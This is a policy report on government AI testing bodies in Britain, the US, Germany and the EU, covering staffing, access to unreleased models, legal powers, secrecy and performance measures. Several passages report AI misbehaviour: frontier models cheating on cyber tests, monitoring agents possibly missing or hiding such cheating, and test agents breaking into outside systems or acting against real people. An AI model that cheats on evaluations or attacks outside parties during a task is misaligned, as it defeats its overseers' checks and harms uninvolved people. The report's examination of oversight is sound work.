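Vetting is harder to relax. Everyone needs a basic check before starting, and the institute strongly prefers people who are eligible for a counter-terrorism check. That check usually requires two years of residence, and Developed Vetting, the most thorough level, at least ten.

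A researcher who moves to London for a 24-month job could therefore finish it before qualifying for the counter-terrorism check. Not every role at UK AISI requires vetting, and it can give such a person research that needs no clearance. But if too many of its best people are new to the UK, the few with clearance will have to do all the sensitive work.

### Testing a former employer

People who have built frontier models are often the best at testing them, and most have worked for the companies that a testing body examines. They may still own shares in a former employer or have close friends there. They may also hope to work there again, which could make them reluctant to embarrass it.

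Departments are responsible for checking the people they appoint by exception. The Civil Service Commission's *Review into appointments by exception delegated to departments* (2024) reports that some make recruits declare conflicts of interest to their director and agree on precautions, and it recommends thorough checks in every department. For a testing body, an obvious precaution is to keep new recruits away from their former employer's models for a time. This is easy with 100 specialists but could be impossible with ten if four of them came from the same company.

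Testers who leave government to work for a developer pose a different risk. A tester who has examined unreleased models from three developers and then joins one of them knows a good deal about the other two. Confidentiality agreements help, but the tester can't forget which approach worked. Britain's Business Appointment Rules govern the jobs that officials take after leaving government, and the Civil Service Commission took on a role in applying them in October 2025 (Civil Service Commission's *Reflecting on our work as 2025 ends*, 2025).

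A long ban on testers joining AI companies after they leave government would protect developers' secrets but would also put off recruits who see government as a two-year break from industry. A shorter ban on working with the same type of model, along with a rule that several people must sign off each test result, seems a better balance.

The White House removed Collin Burns as head of CAISI, treating his background as an Anthropic researcher as a disqualification. Transformer connects the decision to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic, so the White House was hardly applying a neutral conflict-of-interest rule. Such a rule, applied consistently, would also exclude Paul Christiano, CAISI's head of AI safety, because he used to work at OpenAI.

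### Is special treatment fair?

At the top level, the technical allowance almost doubles a UK AISI employee's salary. A policy colleague on the same base salary may work just as hard without receiving the allowance. Special pay in one unit can also draw specialists away from others. DSIT already complains that uneven use of its digital pay scheme encourages people to move around the public sector for more money.

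Hiring contractors, the usual alternative, is more expensive, though. A contractor costs about three times as much as the average civil servant, while the allowance brings pay to at most 1.9 times the base salary. The two ratios measure slightly different things, but a government that is willing to pay contractors' rates has a weak case against paying its own experts more.

A more serious objection to closed hiring is that open competition exists to stop ministers and officials from giving jobs to their friends, and AI safety is a small field in which many people know each other. In 2017 the commission let departments hire staff for Brexit without open competition, for up to three years and on salaries of up to about £142,000 (Foster, 2017, *Civil service recruitment rules eased to help plug Brexit skills gaps*). The FDA, a union for senior civil servants, objected in *Suspending open and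 fair competition for Brexit is a worrying development*.

Departments appointed 4,498 people by exception in 2024–25 and 56,194 through open competition, according to the Civil Service Commission (2025), so exceptions made up about 7% of these appointments. After public interest in some appointments in 2024, the commission reviewed 550 exceptions that departments had approved themselves. It was largely satisfied, but found that some departments had asked for the maximum two years without explaining why they couldn't hold a competition sooner. Common breaches elsewhere include paying above the threshold or extending a contract without approval, according to Civil Service World's *Which departments need to improve their recruitment practices?*.

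UK AISI's hiring arrangement has stronger safeguards than most. The institute advertises many of its jobs publicly and tests candidates' skills, so its hiring is more open than the word "exception" implies. The regulator agreed to the conditions in advance and publishes the names of well-paid recruits. The fixed two-year terms are harder to justify for jobs the institute will always need, such as head of testing. It could fill those jobs through open competition once the first term ends, and let the current holder apply.

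### Hiring at the other testing bodies

CAISI's experts are well regarded but few. Its staff is less than a third the size of UK AISI's. Bitkom puts UK AISI's staff at more than 250 and The Star at about 100, so CAISI could have from about 30 to 80 people. Two or three resignations from a team this small could leave nobody able to test for a particular risk. The removal of CAISI's director is also unlikely to have reassured job candidates.

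AISI Deutschland has started with staff from two existing agencies, which avoids a slow recruitment round but takes specialists away from their previous work. The permanent institute will have to compete for new people, but Germany's ban on preferential treatment (Besserstellungsverbot) generally stops organisations funded mainly by the federal government from paying their employees more than comparable federal staff. Bitkom wants parliament to exempt the institute so that it can pay above public-sector scales.

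Bitkom also proposes at least €100 million for the first two years and €75 million a year after that, with the government releasing the money in stages as the institute hires top people. This would prevent a repeat of the Incubator for AI's unspent budget. But it could create a deadlock, because a leading scientist may want a secure budget before accepting the job. The government could avoid that by releasing enough at the start to guarantee the first team's salaries and computing power.

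The association is right that the technical head should be hired first. It attributes UK AISI's early success in attracting specialists largely to the reputation of its technical leaders and founding team, which took only 11 weeks to assemble. Hiring is difficult for Germany because candidates don't yet know whether their employer will be a public authority or a company, or what it will be allowed to pay.

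The EU AI Office has bought some of its expertise through contracts it put out to tender in 2025. This lets it employ fewer specialists, but their job is harder than that of their British counterparts because they must judge the contractors' work and then defend any legal action the Office takes against companies that can afford far larger technical teams.

### Can AI agents do the testers' work?

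UK AISI told the prime minister, in the letter that Byrne quotes, that AI companies now use AI to build their next models and that there is evidence this is speeding up development. A testing body can use the same tools. Agents can write software for mock networks, adapt old tests to new models and run routine checks overnight, so a small team could do more testing than it could in 2023.

Agents are also a promising way to read the results. Twelve runs of GPT-6.2 Astra and eleven of GPT-6 Astra, at their median lengths, add up to about 650 hours of activity on the Zero Energy network, which would take one person 16 weeks to watch at 40 hours a week. An agent could search the records for signs of cheating and pass suspicious passages to a human.

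But the agent might miss the cheating or fail to report it, since frontier models have themselves cheated on UK AISI's tests. Using a model from a different developer would reduce the chance of a shared blind spot, but it would show one company's unreleased work to a rival's system. A testing body could avoid that by running a model on its own secure machines. It would still need to plant known examples of cheating in the records and measure how many the agent finds.

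Agents will probably save testers more time on building and running tests than on deciding what the results mean. This may not reduce the number of testers needed, because the same technology helps developers release models faster. If each tester can do twice as much but there are twice as many models to test, the team needs to stay the same size. Testers will also need enough experience to notice when an agent's report is wrong, which is a reason to keep them for longer than two years.

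## What can block AI testing that no online service or broadband project faced?

A testing body with a clear mandate, enough money and excellent staff can still be unable to test a model, because the model belongs to a company that doesn't have to share it. UK AISI ran into this problem in September 2026, when it emerged that the White House had asked two American developers to keep new models from the British until US agencies had tested them.

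Only OpenAI can provide an unreleased OpenAI model for testing, and a rival's model is no substitute. The older programmes also depended on outsiders. Germany needed a landowner and a network operator to put up a phone mast, and Verify needed companies to check identities. But in those cases the government was offering money and could look for another supplier if one refused. A foreign government could also block AI testing, whereas none could stop Hesse from putting driving licence applications online.

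### How UK AISI lost its early access

In May 2026 a British minister praised UK AISI in Parliament as one of the only labs in the world to have engaged with every frontier company before the company deployed its models, according to the debate record on Westminster Brief. Less than four months later, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, a model for cybersecurity and the life sciences, without giving it to the institute. This was the first time Anthropic had bypassed UK AISI, according to *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026). Anthropic offered the model only to American organisations and said it was working with the US government to widen access.

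At first this looked like a problem with one company. UK AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release that same week, according to a Cabinet Office statement quoted in AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. When an opposition leader asked Burnham in Parliament about the missing model, he spoke generally about the risks and benefits of AI for national security. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that others in Britain feared the US government would become the only one able to review frontier models.

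On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back new models. A British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg the next day. According to Stan (2026) in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. A senior American official said the government wanted to secure its own systems before partners received the models, and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model "because they're American companies".

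The security argument has some merit, because a model that is good at finding software flaws gives an advantage to whoever has it first, and every extra tester is another place from which it could leak. But British hospitals and banks use much of the same software as American ones, so delaying the British test also delays work to protect them. The claim about a long-standing policy is hard to reconcile with the GPT-6 Astra test, unless US agencies had already finished with that model.

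The request also covered models that were already on sale. Kelly (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna the same day. UK AISI could presumably have used these models as an ordinary customer, although it couldn't do so with Mythos 5.1. It would still have lost the chance to warn the developers before launch, and probably access to the versions without safeguards.

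If US agencies test a model first, they can use up all the time available before launch. Under Trump's June order, the US government asks developers for up to 30 days' access before a model goes to trusted partners. If a developer finishes a model 35 days before launch and US agencies take the full 30, UK AISI has five days left, just enough for a test like the one it ran on GPT-6.2 Astra. If the American review takes a few days longer, UK AISI gets the model when everyone else does. It also can't easily plan around the review, because the White House decided to reveal its framework only to companies that might take part, as Fortune (2026) reported in August.

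On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access returned after 17 days, but that is the time between the two newspaper reports. The interruption was longer for Anthropic, which had released Mythos 5.1 without a British test at least five weeks before the reversal. The best evidence that access returned is that OpenAI gave UK AISI an unreleased model in November.

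No law changed when the access stopped or when it resumed. The companies could legally have refused the request, but few in their position would risk it. In June the Commerce Department had forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks. By July the administration was deciding which organisations could use the most powerful models from both companies, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, although a White House official insisted that participation was voluntary.

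### What British MPs want to change

On 18 November the MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee concluded in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that the UK needed a legal framework for frontier AI. They list ten gaps in British safeguards, including the lack of statutory powers to obtain models. They write that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee access to models before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when the government and a company disagree about whether a model is safe.

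A law on access would solve only the first of those problems. In June a member of the House of Lords complained that UK AISI had found ways around the safeguards on Mythos and Fable 5 and that Anthropic had released the models anyway. The minister replied that the institute had tested both before launch, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*. That didn't answer the complaint, which was that the institute had no say over the launch. The complaint may have been unfair to Anthropic, though, because early testing is meant to let the developer fix what the testers find, and the peer didn't say which weaknesses remained. The committee treats the lack of power to halt a release as a separate gap.

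Ministers have been reluctant to legislate. When an MP asked in July 2025 whether UK AISI would get statutory powers, the minister replied that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use (Clark (2025) in *AI Security Institute*). A year later, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said legislation could eventually be part of the government's approach but noted that the institute already received recent frontier models early. Less than two months later, Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1.

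The government does not appear to have replied to the committee by early December. It had two months to reply to another parliamentary committee's report on AI law, according to Rijo (2026) in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*. The same deadline would make this reply due in mid-January 2027.

The MPs acknowledge that a British law would have limited reach, because American and Chinese companies make most of the leading models. They have therefore asked for evidence on how the UK could secure a global convention on AI safety in 2027, when it holds the presidency of the G20 group of large economies. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) reports that the government was also preparing to call for international regulation in October. An agreement that included the US could prevent a repeat of what happened in September, but the US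 would have to accept a limit on its control over its own companies' models.

### What the EU can demand

The EU has already written such powers into law. The AI Act gives them to the European Commission, which uses them through its AI Office:

| Article | What the Commission can do |
|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and information about a model |
| 92 | Evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do it, and require access, including to source code |
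| 93 | Require the company to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model |
| 101 | Fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Under the Act's timetable, the Commission could use these powers from 2 August 2026. Four months later, at the beginning of December, it was too early to tell how well they work against a developer that resists. A company that depends on European customers has a strong reason to comply, but it could also challenge a demand in court.

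The Commission can evaluate a model only when the company's documents aren't enough to show that it is following the rules, or when the Commission is investigating a "systemic risk", meaning a risk from the most capable models that could cause serious harm across the EU. It must first consult a board of representatives from the member countries. These requirements protect companies from speculative investigations, but meeting them would be slow compared with the four days in which UK AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra.

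The Act also mainly covers models that companies put on the European market, so it probably wouldn't have covered Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic offered only to American organisations. A developer that disliked a European demand could delay its launch in Europe if it was willing to lose the sales. The EU is therefore in a stronger position than Britain once a model is on sale, but its powers don't guarantee the early access that UK AISI gets when developers cooperate.

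### Should governments compel access?

Voluntary access can start at once. An early post by the UK's AI Security Institute shows that it had run several tests of unreleased models before it took that name in February 2025. If it had waited for Parliament to pass a law, it would probably have been unable to test those models before release.

Cooperation can also go deeper than a law could require. UK AISI's specialists work closely with Anthropic and OpenAI to find weaknesses and strengthen safeguards, according to its *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*. A court can make a company hand over a model, but it can't easily make the company's engineers explain why a safeguard behaves strangely. A company acting under compulsion may provide only what the law lists, and a list written in 2026 could be out of date by 2028.

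A tester that relies on a company's goodwill has a reason to avoid offending it. As Wählisch points out, an institute that criticises a company too forcefully could lose access to its next model. The company, meanwhile, can say in its own reports that a government tested the model and leave out what the testers found. UK AISI doesn't seem to have been intimidated so far, since it published the finding that all five frontier models it checked had cheated on cyber tasks. But outsiders would struggle to tell if it had softened or left out other criticisms.

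Voluntary testing can also put the companies that take part at a disadvantage. A developer that submits its model may have to delay the launch or admit to weaknesses, while a rival that refuses can sell its product straight away. If every developer were required to submit its models, no company would gain by refusing.

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group, wants a dedicated regulator that could compel access, set conditions for release and intervene when it identifies harm, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). UK AISI could then remain the trusted tester while the regulator issued orders. But the regulator would need its own experts or have to borrow UK AISI's. The Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, notes that many existing British regulators lack resources, powers and technical knowledge of AI.

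A British legal power is useful against a reluctant company but weak against a determined American government, so whether it would have helped in September depends on how far Washington was prepared to go. In response to a mere request, OpenAI and Anthropic could have told the White House that British law left them no choice. If the US had used export controls, as it did in June, the companies would have had to break one country's law or the other's, and they would almost certainly have obeyed the US, where they are based. They could also have avoided the conflict by not selling the model in Britain.

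Parliament would also need to watch a testing body more closely if it could force companies to hand over their most valuable product. In September the chair of the Business and Trade Committee complained that UK AISI had not confirmed a meeting request for almost two months (Byrne (2026) in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*). Such a delay is discourteous from a research institute, but it would be a serious failing in a body with those powers.

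A reserve power seems the best compromise. The law could guarantee the government a minimum period to test each new frontier model sold in Britain, and the institute would use this power only when a company stopped cooperating. Some companies might then offer only the minimum, but free testing by specialists would still give them a reason to cooperate.

### When politicians control the results

Even a tester with full access may not be free to publish what it finds. In May 2026, CAISI had testing agreements with five leading AI companies, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). In June, the Wall Street Journal reported that the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing its results. CAISI was still expected to test models internally and work with other agencies, according to Gizmodo, so the restriction mainly affected people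 outside government.

One of the objections came from Ted Budd, a senator in the president's own Republican Party. He wrote to two White House officials on 26 June asking them to let CAISI publish as much as possible. Budd (2026) argues that open findings help other researchers, and that CAISI's reports on the Chinese developer DeepSeek help American businesses avoid unsafe products. He also notes that the June order lets the director of the NSA decide when to share the new classified assessments with developers and researchers.

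Some secrecy is reasonable, because criminals could use a detailed report to learn which model is best at breaking into networks or how to get around its safeguards. This risk justifies leaving out the method, but rarely the result. UK AISI published how often GPT-6.2 Astra beat its hardest cyber test, and the NCSC could warn British organisations the same day. Secrecy also protects very little when, as with CAISI's DeepSeek reports, anyone can already download the models.

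Ministers in charge of broadband and online services had just as much reason to hide bad news, but they were less able to. Residents know whether they have fast internet, and an auditor can count the homes a company has connected. If a government keeps an alarming AI test result secret, outsiders can't tell it apart from a test that found nothing or one that the government never ran.

Britain has been more open so far, partly because the prime minister chose to publish the November letter from the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). But UK AISI is part of the government, so a later prime minister could give it the same instruction that CAISI received. Wählisch recommends that the German institute have stable funding and the freedom to publish inconvenient findings, and both would be worth having at UK AISI too.

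### When the subject changes faster than the tests

Requirements also changed in the older programmes. German officials had to revise their catalogue of services whenever the law changed, and British ministers raised their broadband target from 24 megabits per second to a gigabit. But governments made those changes themselves and could have slowed them down. The definition of a megabit also stayed the same, so engineers could compare a new line with an old one.

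AI developers' release schedules determine how fast a testing body must work. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released at least five models in about three weeks: GPT-6 Astra, Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. A single team that spent four days on each would have needed 20 days, leaving no time to write up the results or build a harder test. UK AISI can run some tests at the same time, but the same few specialists have to interpret the results.

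A test also stops distinguishing between models once they all pass it. Both Astra models solved Zero Energy in every run they finished, so the testers could tell them apart only by speed and cost. To find out how much harder a network each model could break into, the testers need a new range, and its scores won't be directly comparable with the old ones.

Model evaluation, which UK AISI called "a new and rapidly evolving science" in an early post, still has no unit as dependable as the megabit. Testers partly solve this problem by estimating how long each task would take a person, which gives them a common scale. These estimates become less reliable as tasks get longer, because few experts can spare several weeks to attempt a mock attack.

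### When the test itself does harm

Testing a dangerous AI model can itself be risky. A badly built online service can also hurt people, for instance by leaving them without a benefit they need, but the harm usually comes after launch, and officials can limit it by trying the service on a few volunteers first.

In August, UK AISI disclosed that its agents had acted against real people during a test in July. Wählisch writes that the testers weren't actively monitoring the agents.

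Companies had similar trouble that summer. OpenAI disclosed in July that models had broken into another company's systems during a cyber evaluation, and Meta disclosed in August that a mistake in a test's setup had let one of its models attack an outside service, according to eWeek. Three organisations with strong technical staff had lost control of a test, so carelessness at one institute does not fully explain these failures.

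The conditions that make an AI test informative, such as missing safeguards and a live internet connection, also make it dangerous. Testers could run tests on a sealed network, which is much safer, but it contains only what its builders thought to include. A model that would have succeeded by using something on the open internet may fail there and look harmless.

The risk also grows with the amount of testing. Nobody has published enough data to calculate real rates, but suppose one run in 200 led to serious trouble outside the test. A body that did 200 runs a year would then have about a 63% chance of at least one such incident (1 − 0.995²⁰⁰). If better monitoring cut the risk to one run in 2,000, the yearly chance would fall to about 10%. A government that asks its testers to examine more models, more realistically and in less time should expect more incidents unless it also pays for people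 to watch the tests.

Incidents can in turn lead developers to deny a testing body access. A developer has good reason to hesitate before lending an unreleased model, with its safeguards off, to a tester who recently lost control of one. UK AISI's openness about the July incident probably helped it keep access, since OpenAI gave it GPT-6 Astra within weeks of the disclosure.

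## How can a government tell early that its testing body is stalling?

A testing body can lose its access to new models, or the people who know how to test them, months before anyone outside notices. Ministers therefore need figures that get worse as soon as the work starts to go wrong. The older digital programmes published many figures, but some kept improving whether or not people used what the government had paid for.

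### Figures that hid the delays

Germany's old dashboard counted a whole bundle of services as online once one of them was, and gave the bundle the quality rating of its best service, even if only one town offered that service. By this method, the best state had 50% of the bundles online across its territory in January 2026. When Büchel and colleagues counted services individually, no state exceeded about 21%.

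Federal auditors criticised the old method in 2023 and 2024, and since July 2025 the government has published data on each service instead. The new data are less misleading but much harder to read. The file that Büchel and colleagues downloaded has over a million rows because it lists each service separately for every district and town that offers it. A minister is unlikely to use it to check whether the programme is on schedule.

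Britain's main broadband indicator is the share of premises that a gigabit network has "passed", meaning that a company could connect them, even if nobody there has ordered it. DSIT puts coverage at 86% in July 2025 and says the government met its target of 85% by the end of that year. But according to ISPreview, in 2025 only 42% of the premises that could get full fibre (a line that runs all the way to the building) had taken it.

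Take-up has since improved. For the first time, more than half of the households that can get full fibre subscribe to it, according to figures from the communications regulator, Ofcom, cited in UK Progress Atlas' *Gigabit broadband is now available to nine in ten UK homes* (2026).

Low take-up doesn't prove that a programme has failed. People may not know that a new network has arrived, or may be waiting for an old contract to end. In some areas the take-up rate has fallen while the number of connections rose, according to Ofcom's *About this data fixed broadband coverage and full fibre take up 2026*. Suppose 4,000 of the 10,000 covered homes in a town have full fibre. A company then extends the network to another 10,000 homes, and 2,000 of them sign up at first. Connections rise by half, but take-up falls from 40% to 30%.

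The national average also makes subsidised networks look less useful than they are, because subsidies go mainly to rural areas, where take-up is higher. In 2025, take-up was 56% in rural areas and 40% in urban ones, probably because rural people had worse alternatives.

A testing body could have the same problem with percentages. If developers released twice as many models, the share it tested could fall even in a year when it tested more models than ever. It should therefore report both the number of models released and the number it tested.

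### Deadlines without a start date

In October 2025 the German government adopted a modernisation agenda for the federal administration. One target is to audit "selected" public services within 24 months, but it doesn't specify which services or how many. Another is for ministries to start using AI to automate public services within six months. It also sets no number, so one application in one office would meet it.

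The agenda doesn't say when the work on each target starts, so nobody can tell when the 24 months are up. Germany's Federal Audit Office (Bundesrechnungshof) concluded in its July 2026 report that delays would go unnoticed. It also found no measures for the agenda's broader goals, such as creating "clear added value" for citizens and companies.

The digital ministry was supposed to give all ministries a shared project-monitoring tool within four months. It had a pilot version in February 2026, roughly on time, but did not expect regular operation before that autumn, a year after the government adopted the agenda. It then told the auditors that it would put the operation of the final version out to tender by early 2027. In the meantime it advised other ministries against using the pilot, because every project they entered would make the move to the final version harder. As a result, nobody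 had an overall picture of progress, although many projects were running and some should already have reached their first targets.

The ministry replied that the agenda was meant to be a lean document for steering the work, and promised to press for start dates, end dates and measures once the software tool was ready. Keeping the document lean is reasonable, since officials who spend their time writing reports get less done. But the ministry could have started recording dates and measures in a spreadsheet in October 2025, without waiting for the tool.

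The auditors found similar gaps in the Deutschland-Stack, the planned common platform for online services. The ministry produced a schedule of milestones only in May 2026, a year after the decision to build the platform. The schedule didn't show the dependencies between projects, so a delay to one component could surprise everyone who needed it. The ministry has since started regular reporting on the platform's core.

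The same ministry shares responsibility for AISI Deutschland. Almost any change would fulfil a promise to "increase the institute's capacity", just as almost any audits would fulfil a promise to audit "selected" services. A better target would be to test three unreleased frontier models from at least two developers by 1 July 2027 and send the findings to each developer before launch. If the institute had tested none by April 2027, it would clearly be behind.

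### What to measure at a testing body

Six measures would reveal most of the ways a testing body can stall. The table gives the latest public evidence on each. A dash means none of the named sources gives a figure.

| Measure | Sign of trouble | UK AISI | CAISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of major releases it could test | Developers withhold models | Over 30 models tested in total; share – | Over 40 evaluations by May 2026; share – |
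| Days of access before release | Testers have to skip tests | About 7 for GPT-6.2 Astra | – |
| Days from access to report | Findings arrive too late to use | 21 for GPT-6.2 Astra | – |
| Findings that led to a change | Nobody acts on the results | Dozens of vulnerabilities found; changes – | – |
| Vacancies | Tests wait for specialists | 8 job listings in October 2026 | – |
| Staff turnover | Experience leaves with people | – | – |

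The public report came 21 days after testing began. OpenAI needed the findings much sooner, so a testing body should record separately when it tells the developer, ministers and the public. Cavanaugh and Camilleri are the source for the "dozens" of vulnerabilities.

The number of models tested is the closest thing UK AISI has to an official measure of output, but it is a poor one. In October 2025 a minister told Parliament that the institute had tested over 30 models since November 2023, according to Westminster Brief. techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) gave the same figure that December, and DSIT repeated it in its annual report the following July. If the institute had kept up its earlier pace, it would have tested about 36 models by the end of March 2026, when DSIT's reporting year ended. "More than 30" would therefore have been true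 whether testing had continued at that pace or stopped in October.

A running total also can't fall, even when the testing body is testing a smaller share of new models. Of the five or more models that Anthropic and OpenAI released in September 2026, UK AISI probably tested only GPT-6 Astra before release. Kelly reports that Anthropic twice declined to submit a model within a month, and OpenAI released its other two models just before the White House's request became public. A tested share of at most one in five would have alarmed any minister who saw it, but the total number of models tested remained above 30.

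DSIT's annual report for 2025–26 has 12 key indicators, and none of them measures UK AISI's work. The institute comes under the goal of "technology you can trust", whose only indicator is the share of adults who have recently come across potentially harmful content online. The government could not tell from that figure whether the institute had doubled its testing or stopped.

Figures on money are easier to find. The AI Security Institute says its funding is £66 million a year, and DSIT's four-year research budget includes £240 million for it, or £60 million a year. A stalled institute could spend the same amount, so a government can't tell from funding alone whether its testing body is stalling.

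CAISI's count dates from the month before the administration stopped its publications, so outsiders may struggle to get a newer one. The EU AI Office could not use its main powers over developers until August 2026, so there is little to count so far. Because the office can demand access, it should also record how many days each company takes to comply.

The earliest warning signs are probably staff vacancies and cuts in the number of days developers give the body access to their models. A team that can't replace its pathogen specialist can still finish the tests that person designed, and a developer can cut access from 20 days to 12 and then to 5 without ever refusing it. The number of completed tests may therefore not fall until six months after the problem began.

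### From 20 releases to four responses

Suppose developers release 20 major models in a year. The testing body can get access to 80% of them, tests half of those before release, and gets a recorded response to half of its tests. A recorded response means the developer or a responsible official has written down what they will do about the findings, even if they decide to do nothing. Four of the 20 models are then both tested before release and given a recorded response (20 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5).

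An official could truthfully report that the body has access to 80% of major models, although only 20% of them went through the whole process. The table shows how improvements at each step would change the result:

| Scenario | Accessible | Tested before release | With a recorded response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 16 | 8 | 4 |
| All releases are accessible | 20 | 10 | 5 |
| All accessible models get a test in time | 16 | 16 | 8 |
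| Every test gets a response | 16 | 8 | 8 |
| Testing and responses both rise to 75% | 16 | 12 | 9 |
| All releases are accessible, but the testers have no spare time | 20 | 8 | 4 |

Perfect access adds only one model, because access was already the strongest step. Getting a response to every test doubles the result and may take little work, since someone mostly just has to write an answer. Multiplying the percentages assumes that the testers can handle half of any extra models, but a team that is already fully occupied would gain nothing from better access, as the last row shows.

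These percentages are volatile because the numbers are small, but a government could still learn something from them in less than a year. At 20 releases a year, it would see about five each quarter. If it had an 80% chance of getting access to each model, independently of the others, the chance of getting access to at most one of the five would be less than 1%. In reality the chances aren't independent, because one White House request can hold back several models at once, and a minister would want to hear about a cause like that within days.

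### How the figures could mislead

A testing body, or the minister who answers for it, could improve all six measures without improving the testing. For example, "major release" is open to interpretation. Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations, so a British official could leave it off the list of major releases and report a better share. Someone outside the institute should set the definition before the year begins.

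Testers could also cover more models by testing each one less thoroughly. More computing power can raise a model's score, so a body that halved the computing power for each test might report more tests and fewer dangerous models. The body should publish its typical computing limit and number of attempts per test next to its test count.

Counting findings is just as unreliable. The AI Security Institute says it has found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested, so the share of models with at least one finding would be 100% every year. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* says the findings strengthen safeguards in real systems and help companies decide how to release models. A more useful count would include only serious weaknesses that the developer fixed and the testers could no longer exploit when they tried again.

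Managers can lower the vacancy rate by abolishing posts they have failed to fill. Average turnover can look low even if the one person who left was the only expert on biological risks. A testing body could guard against both problems by reporting how many types of risk have fewer than two people able to lead a test.

Pressure to complete more tests could also tempt a team to watch each one less closely. When UK AISI reports how many tests it has completed, it should therefore also report incidents like the one in July, when its agents acted against real people. But ministers shouldn't reward a low number of incidents, or staff may stop reporting them.

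Misleading figures can come from honest mistakes. Büchel and colleagues found that some German authorities had apparently reported services as finished by mistake, although applicants could not yet submit all their evidence online. Clear definitions would help with such mistakes as well as with deliberate misreporting.

### Who could check the secret figures?

Some of this information has to stay secret, at least for a while. A public list of unfixed weaknesses would help attackers, and a developer could use a list of unfilled posts to work out which of its claims nobody can currently check.

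Whether to name developers that refuse access is a harder question. According to Rowe's *MPs on AI*, a committee of MPs reported in 2024 that the British institute had been unable to test some companies' models before release, and asked the next government to name any that had refused. The MPs believed that such companies had broken an agreement made at the 2023 summit, and it is fair to hold a company to a public promise. But an institute without legal powers could lose its remaining cooperation by naming companies. It would do better to publish yearly totals of refusals and give the names to a parliamentary committee in confidence.

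Even totals can identify a company when there are only five or so leading developers. If four have announced that the institute tested their models, readers can guess which one refused. Publishing the totals six months late would lessen this problem. UK AISI's Frontier AI Trends Report has already taken a similar approach to test results by combining two years of evaluations.

Germany's auditors offer an example of how to check a government body's progress confidentially. In November 2025 the federal parliament's budget committee asked the digital ministry to report on its modernisation work by 31 July 2026. It asked the Bundesrechnungshof, the federal audit office, to follow that work and report by the same date, so the committee would not have to rely on the ministry's account alone. The auditors' report went to the committee first, and its cover page forbids publication. The German news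 outlet netzpolitik.org has since published a copy. The leak did little harm because the report covered IT planning, but any such report on AI testing should leave out details of an unfixed weakness in a frontier model.

Auditors could check a testing body without knowing how to break into a network. They could pick three releases at random and use the dated records to trace when the developer offered access, which tests the team ran, who received the findings and what they replied. A specialist with security clearance could then judge whether the tests were thorough. In Britain, the National Audit Office could check the records. Parliamentarians can also handle secret material, as they do on the Intelligence and Security Committee, which examines the intelligence agencies largely in private.

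An ordinary committee can check a good deal in public. On 13 October 2026, MPs questioned former OpenAI and Anthropic employees, then representatives of four AI companies, and finally UK AISI and senior officials, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). Asking developers and testers on the same day how much access the testers got makes it harder for either side to exaggerate. Fixing a hearing date every quarter would also prevent another long wait for UK AISI to confirm a meeting, as happened that summer.

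A yearly check alone would be too slow. At the pace UK AISI has measured, frontier models' cyber capabilities grow more than fivefold in a year, and DSIT's annual report came out more than three months after the year it covers. The committee should therefore get the six figures every quarter and hear within a week if a developer withholds a major model. Auditors could check the figures once a year.
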